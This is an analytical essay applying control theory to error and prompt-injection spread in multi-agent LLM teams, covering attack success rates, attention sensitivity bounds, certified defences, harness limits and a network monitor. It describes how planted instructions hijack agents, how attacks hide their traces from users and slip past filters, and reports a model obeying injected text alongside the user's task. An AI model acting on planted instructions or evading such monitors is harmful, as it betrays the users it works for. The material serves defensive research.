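*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) also uses a threshold of 1, for a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. A defence that checks claims, adjusts trust and isolates unreliable agents lowered the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81 and the share of false claims from 11.8 to 7.2 percent. A separate amplification factor fell from 1.34 to 1.08 but stayed above 1. The two results could both be right if old errors die out while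 agents keep adding new ones.

### Composing measured responses

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a gain matrix. It estimates how each agent responds to errors in its input and then combines these responses along the workflow, rather than estimating one infection rate for a whole team.

Yu and colleagues run every question twice under matched conditions, once normally and once with an error inserted into the input of one or more agents. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed on each of four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

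They then fit two matrices for each agent v:

x_in = A_v f_v

x_out = M_v x_in

Here f_v lists the inserted error and the changes in the messages the agent reads. A_v describes how these combine into a change in the agent's input x_in, and M_v describes how the agent turns that into a change in its output x_out. Both matrices have four rows, so they can represent effects such as a factual error in the input making the output less relevant. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices by regression, allowing no negative entries.

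To predict a new case, they measure only the inserted error. They calculate the change in the first agent's output, pass it to the agents that read that output, and continue in the order the agents run. If the workflow contains a loop, they write out its rounds one after another and treat each call to an agent as a separate step.

The calculation is simple with one scale instead of four. Suppose a researcher passes on 0.8 of any error, and two analysts who read the researcher's work pass on 0.5 and 0.9 of the error they receive. An editor takes in 0.6 of each analyst's error, and half of the total reaches the final text. An inserted error of 0.5 becomes 0.4 after the researcher, 0.2 and 0.36 after the analysts, and 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.36) × 0.5 = 0.168 in the final text. Multiplying the fractions along each path, adding the products, and multiplying the sum by the initial error gives the same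 result.

Paired runs matter because errors that occur together in ordinary logs may not have spread from one agent to another. If the researcher and the editor read the same faulty database, their errors will occur together even if the editor ignores the researcher. Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that when such a hidden factor is present, more logs don't remove the error in predicting the effect of a deliberate change.

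### Better rankings than magnitudes

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over the questions in each experimental condition, was 0.83 to 0.85. The best alternative, a regression from the inserted error straight to the final output, reached 0.36 to 0.58. Knowing how individual agents respond and how they are connected therefore makes it much easier to predict which conditions are most susceptible.

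It helps much less with the size of the change in a single answer. The mean absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the magnitudes weren't always accurate even when the rankings were good. For questions about DNA, the rank correlation was 0.93 and the mean error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the mean error was 0.39.

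A small-gain test checks whether the loop gain is below 1, so ranking teams correctly by gain is not enough. Suppose the true loop gains of three teams are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and a method estimates 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The method ranks the teams correctly but declares the third stable, although its true gain is above 1. Errors on individual links compound because the loop gain is the product of the link gains. If a loop has four links and a true gain of 1.2, underestimating each link's gain by 10 percent gives an estimated loop gain of 0.79.

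Even if this method's estimates were accurate, they would be average responses, but the small-gain theorem requires upper bounds. An agent that ignores nine errors and triples the tenth has an average response of 0.3 if the errors are equally large, but a gain of 3. The method also writes out loops as a fixed number of rounds, so every workflow becomes a one-way network with a spectral radius of 0. It can predict the result of those rounds but can't test whether further rounds would amplify the error. It also predicts no change when nobody inserts an error, so it leaves out the fresh errors that Parks and Alharthi found to be so important.

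A ranking is enough to choose where to intervene. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled agents by replacing their instructions, then let each repair method restore one agent. One method, based on a related calculation, subtracted the damage each agent had inherited from the agents before it and restored the agent with the most damage left. This raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of the intact teams.

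In their data, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that reads the shared input received the same false information. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In the small-gain formula, both cases have the same gain matrix but different disturbances. A team that tests its system by misleading one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the harm from a faulty source that all the agents read.

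### What each study counts as an error

The numbers from these studies are hard to compare because they track different things.

| Study | What it tracks | Can it register an "error" in a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, main fit | Whether an output contains an exact codeword | Yes |
| Parks and Alharthi | Distance from the correct number, added up over twelve steps | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Change in content between two runs, scored by a model | Yes |
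| Liu | Change in an agent's preferences among five strategies | Yes |
| Jamshidi | Share of claims that are unsupported and incorrect | No |

Suppose an agent reads a false figure and replies, "The report says 93 workers, but the correct number is 13." If 93 were the codeword, Xie and colleagues' matching rule would count this agent as infected, although in their other experiments they exclude claims that an agent explicitly rejects. Yu and colleagues would probably record a change in content, because the reply in the normal run wouldn't mention 93. Parks and Alharthi would record an error of zero if the agent passed on 13.

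A change can be an improvement. Yu and colleagues don't require the normal run to be correct, so an inserted sentence that prompts a better answer still produces a positive score. In a small trial by Liu, agents solved 5 of 30 programming problems before preferences spread along a chain and 9 of 30 afterwards.

The scoring itself adds uncertainty, as expected from the earlier discussion of distances between texts. Yu and colleagues told the model that scored the runs for their predictions which error they had inserted, but instructed it not to use this as evidence. They later compared scores with those of two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less on hallucination (0.60). That comparison tested a different scoring procedure, so it doesn't validate the scores behind the predictions.

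Calculating a loop gain also requires measuring error in the same unit all the way round the loop. The infection rate of 0.92 in the chain is the probability that an agent repeats a codeword, while a response of 0.92 in Yu and colleagues' matrices means that the output changes almost as much as the input. The product of these two numbers wouldn't show whether an error shrinks as it goes round the loop.

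## Adversarial inputs and small changes of text

Most of the disturbances discussed so far came from faulty counters, rounding or a model's own mistakes. An attacker, however, picks the disturbance that does the most harm. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it while working for someone else may carry it out.

In principle, stability theory already covers attackers, because a gain or an input-to-state stability (ISS) bound holds for the worst input of a given size, whoever chooses it. For the backlog loop with g = 0.8 and disturbances of at most 10 jobs a minute, the earlier limit of 50 jobs holds even if an attacker knows all the equations and watches the queue.

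The same argument applies to planted text only if four premises hold: the text enters the loop as an input, its size is limited, the agent has a finite gain, and the calculation uses the largest gain rather than a typical one. The first premise holds. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), for example, an attack is text added to the output of one tool call, after which the agent continues its loop. The other three are much harder to satisfy.

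### Small texts with large effects

Adding a 12-word sentence to a 2,000-word log lengthens it by 0.6 percent. If the sentence is an instruction to keep only two of the agent's ten workers, and the agent obeys, the backlog grows by 800 jobs in the first minute, whereas an equally long remark about the weather can have no effect.

The effect also depends on where the agent finds the text. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks planted in group chats succeeded against every model tested, while attacks in emails succeeded 2 to 20 percent of the time. Attacks in Gists, short files shared on GitHub, never worked against four of the models but worked 20 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

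Measuring how much the agent's work changes doesn't solve the problem either. In *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still completed the user's request in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a user who looks only at the finished work might notice nothing.

If every planted text counts as size 1, as in the discussion of ISS, the bound has to cover the most harmful text. For an agent that might obey any instruction, it has to cover the worst thing the agent's tools allow it to do.

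### Ties between two actions

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that it is choosing between ordering 13 workers and ordering 3, and that z is the first score minus the second. At temperature T, the probability of ordering 13 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

At temperature 0, the model picks the option with the higher score. If z falls from 0.001 to −0.001, the order drops by ten workers, a ratio of 5,000 workers per unit of z. Halving the change in z doubles this ratio, so no finite incremental gain holds across a tie. An ordinary gain with an offset of ten workers may still exist, as for the earlier rule that jumps at a threshold.

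Sampling at temperature 1 makes p vary continuously with z. The same change in z lowers p only from 0.50025 to 0.49975, and the average order by 0.005 workers. But each order is still either 13 or 3, and two runs on the same context give different orders half the time. Sampling therefore helps to bound the average order, but a bound on every run has to treat it as another disturbance of up to ten workers.

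Text consists of whole tokens, so two different contexts can't be arbitrarily close, and exact ties may be rare. An agent with a limited context length has only finitely many possible contexts, so its incremental gain is finite. This gain may be far too large to be useful, like the ISS bound for a loop with clipped values.

### The sensitivity of attention

The scores come from a transformer, whose attention layers update each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. The weights depend on inner products, which grow with the square of the vectors' length. With long enough vectors, a tiny change can shift nearly all the weight from one token to another, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

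In practice, normalisation layers keep the vectors within some radius R. For the masked attention in models that write text, where a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ ( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )^(1/2)

where n is the number of tokens, A is the matrix that compares them, and V is the matrix that transforms the average. If ‖V‖ and ‖A‖R² are both 1, the bound is 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000. Measurements on the older models BERT and GPT-2 suggest that ‖A‖R² is at least 100, which raises the second figure to about 17,000 for a single layer.

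The growth with √n comes from cases where one token draws the attention of most others. Moving its vector by 1 can then move about n outputs by 1 each, which is a distance of √n in the Euclidean norm. Castin and colleagues found that the constant usually grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n, on passages of up to 100 tokens from a novel and news stories. It grew with √n on inputs they constructed to be difficult. Making a passage 16 times as long would double the sensitivity at the first rate and quadruple it at the second. The constructed inputs were vectors, though, and there may be no text that produces them.

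Stacking layers makes the bound much larger. If h has Lipschitz constant L, a layer that outputs x + h(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L, and the bounds for successive layers multiply. With 48 such layers and L = 1, the bound is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this layer-by-layer argument to support the continuity of a model's output probabilities, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) warns that knowing a constant exists does not give its size.

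Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a tighter local bound from the distribution of each token's attention, and use it in training to make models less sensitive. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network during training. However, such bounds apply only to pairs of sequences of the same length, and an attacker usually adds tokens.

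### One bad input in a thousand

Suppose an agent can receive 1,000 different inputs, 999 with gain 0.5 and one with gain 50. Its average gain is

(999 × 0.5 + 50) / 1000 ≈ 0.55

If the environment passes errors back unchanged, the loop looks safe on average. The small-gain theorem, however, needs the largest gain, which is 50.

A team that tests 100 random inputs has a 90 percent chance of missing the bad one, and would need about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the bad input arrives only by chance, an error of 1 jumps to 50, but the loop recovers and the error falls below 1 again after six ordinary rounds.

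An attacker who finds the bad input can send it repeatedly. If the attacker sends it every round, an error of 1 grows to 50, then 2,500, then 125,000. If the attacker sends it every sixth round, the error still grows by a factor of 1.56 per cycle. The error shrinks only if at least six ordinary rounds separate the attacks, in which case each cycle multiplies it by 0.78 or less. A guarantee based on average gain therefore needs a limit on how often the attacker can act.

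### Measured success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to find such inputs for 13 models. To succeed in most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so ordinary attackers would probably succeed less often.

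*INFUSE* (October 2026) reports a higher average attack success rate, 19.6 percent of attacked runs, across many models, some of them old. For recent models, the laboratories' own tests are more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) counts both successful attempts and scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows its results with extended thinking on.

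| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successes, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successes, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

An average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. In the computer-use row, 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts is 15 successes, all from one scenario, where the rate was therefore 7.5 percent. In coding, if every attempt had the same 0.56 percent chance of success, we would expect about 27 broken scenarios. There were 13, so the successes must have clustered there too.

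Measured resistance to planted instructions depends on the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions in OpenAI's own automated test. On a separate set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 2 percent on an earlier, smaller set from the same company.

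These models are much harder to mislead than those of early 2026. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. But zero successes in 1,290 browser attempts doesn't prove that the worst-case gain is zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

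### Certificates for changed words

Certified robustness requires a proof that no change of a given size can alter a decision. Failed attacks don't provide that proof, because there may be a successful one that nobody has found yet.

One method, randomised smoothing, runs a detector on many randomly altered copies of a text and averages its verdicts. Suppose each token is masked with probability β, and the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks hide every replaced token, and the detector can't distinguish the altered text from the original. If g is the average verdict, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, then

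g(altered text) ≥ g(original text) − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and an original verdict of 1, the average stays above 0.5 for up to six replaced tokens, but the detector receives only a tenth of the text. With β = 0.5 it receives half, but the guarantee covers only one replaced token. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with others of similar meaning, which should preserve more of the sentence.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive sharper certificates for detectors of harmful requests. They certify a detector based on GPT-4o against the replacement of, on average, about two tokens anywhere in the request. The average is 6.4 tokens for a detector based on Llama-3-8B when the attacker can change only an ending added to the request.

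A planted sentence can easily be 20 tokens long. When Chen and colleagues attacked randomised defences with suffixes of that length, the defences resisted more than 60 percent of the time. They think the true worst-case rate is much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and randomness may only make the successful suffixes harder to find. Most of the non-randomised defences they tested failed almost every time against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence.

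In control terms, a certificate guarantees that the detector's decision has zero incremental gain for changes up to a certain distance, and gives no bound beyond it. It covers only the decision to block or allow a text. If the detector allows a harmful instruction from the start, the certificate doesn't limit what the agent does with it.

### Limits outside the model

The harness can restore a bound without making the model less sensitive, most effectively by cutting the path from untrusted text to the agent's actions. For example, an ordinary program could extract the queue length from a monitoring page and pass only that number to the model. The gain from the page's wording to the number of workers is then zero, whatever instructions the page contains.

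An agent that has to summarise emails can't work this way. Instead, once it has opened an email from outside, its harness could block payments and outgoing messages until a person approves them. The rest of the agent's work would be unaffected.

An attacker who controls the monitoring page can still falsify the number, but checking values before use limits the disturbance. If the harness compares each reading with a second counter that is trustworthy, and replaces any reading that differs from it by more than 100 jobs, the reading error n never exceeds 100. With K = 0.3, a backlog that starts on target then stays within 150 jobs of it. The loop's gain is unchanged, because a false reading inside the limit has the same effect as it would without the check.

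A check on the agent's output can lower the gain itself if the limit it sets shrinks with the error. Suppose the harness applies the rule with K = 0.3 to the trustworthy counter and lets the model's answer differ from the result by at most one worker per 1,000 jobs of excess. The model can then add at most 0.1 to the multiplier of 0.8, so without other disturbances every error shrinks by at least a tenth each minute, whatever text the model receives.

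Tool permissions limit the damage from each action, but they bound the total harm only if the environment damps the effects. If the scaling tool accepts between 5 and 20 workers, an attacker who controls the agent completely can still hold it at five when the plan calls for ten. In the queue where half of any excess leaves each minute, each worker clears 45 jobs a minute, so the five missing workers add 225 jobs a minute and raise the backlog by at most 225/0.5 = 450 jobs. In the queue where impatient clients resubmit jobs, each worker clears 100 jobs a minute, so the five missing workers add 500 jobs a minute. The excess reaches about 8,000 jobs after ten minutes and keeps growing. Money spent does not come back by itself either, so an agent that may spend 100 dollars at a time also needs a limit on its total spending.

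The safeguards in Anthropic's tests are learned. One inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and in the browser tests another blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 5 percent of attacks independently, 0.25 percent would get past both. But an attacker can search for texts that both miss, and the gain for such a text is as large as it was without safeguards. Learned filters lower the average gain, which makes attacks harder, but they don't guarantee a lower maximum.

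OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user for approval. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The policy works only if the model follows it, and planted text might cause the model not to. A harness that holds back every payment until the user approves it doesn't have this weakness, although the user may still approve a wrong payment.

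### Monitoring a network of agents

In a team of agents, the harness can also monitor how influence spreads. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates after every turn how much each agent influences each of the others through messages, shared memory, tool results and the way tasks run. Here, one agent influences another if the first agent's activity helps predict what the second does next, beyond what the second's own history predicts.

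The estimates form a matrix, and the monitor tracks its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. It flags a possible attack when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ rise while the relative gap, g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks. It raises the alarm immediately if a strong enough path also runs through the network and the influence either changes its pattern abruptly or spreads over several channels. Otherwise, it waits about 1/g turns, or four turns when g = 0.25, and checks whether the signs persist.

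Across 727 scenarios in four agent frameworks, the monitor detected 79 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 74 percent within five turns. Detection fell to 61 percent when the monitor used only messages. In AutoGen it caught 87 percent of attacks, compared with 71 percent for a language model that read the whole record afterwards and 65 percent for the best competing monitor. For LLM Debate, the same comparison gives 84 percent, but the results for each type of attack are all between 72 and 76 percent, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from different runs.

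The printed formula raises another question. Before computing the singular values, Venkatesh and colleagues divide each influence A(i,j) by

√( r(i) c(j) + ε )

where r(i) is the total influence of agent i on others, c(j) is the total influence on agent j, and ε is a small constant. If two agents influence only each other, both entries become 1 when ε is negligible, however strong the influence is. In fact, for any number of agents, this division makes λ₁ exactly 1 apart from the effect of ε. The alarm, however, requires λ₁ to rise. The program they tested must therefore differ from the formula or depend on the size of ε.

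λ₁ is derived from how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's. It is not a loop gain, so comparing it with 1 would not show whether errors grow. The monitor is better understood as a pattern detector, and its usefulness depends on how common attacks are. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, 100,000 runs produce about 79 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones.

An alarm also has to lead to action, such as disconnecting the agent where the attack began. The monitor identified that agent correctly in 73 to 86 percent of successful attacks. Until the agent is disconnected or other action is taken, the error can keep growing, and an error that doubles every turn is 32 times as large after five turns. Venkatesh and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the monitor to future work.
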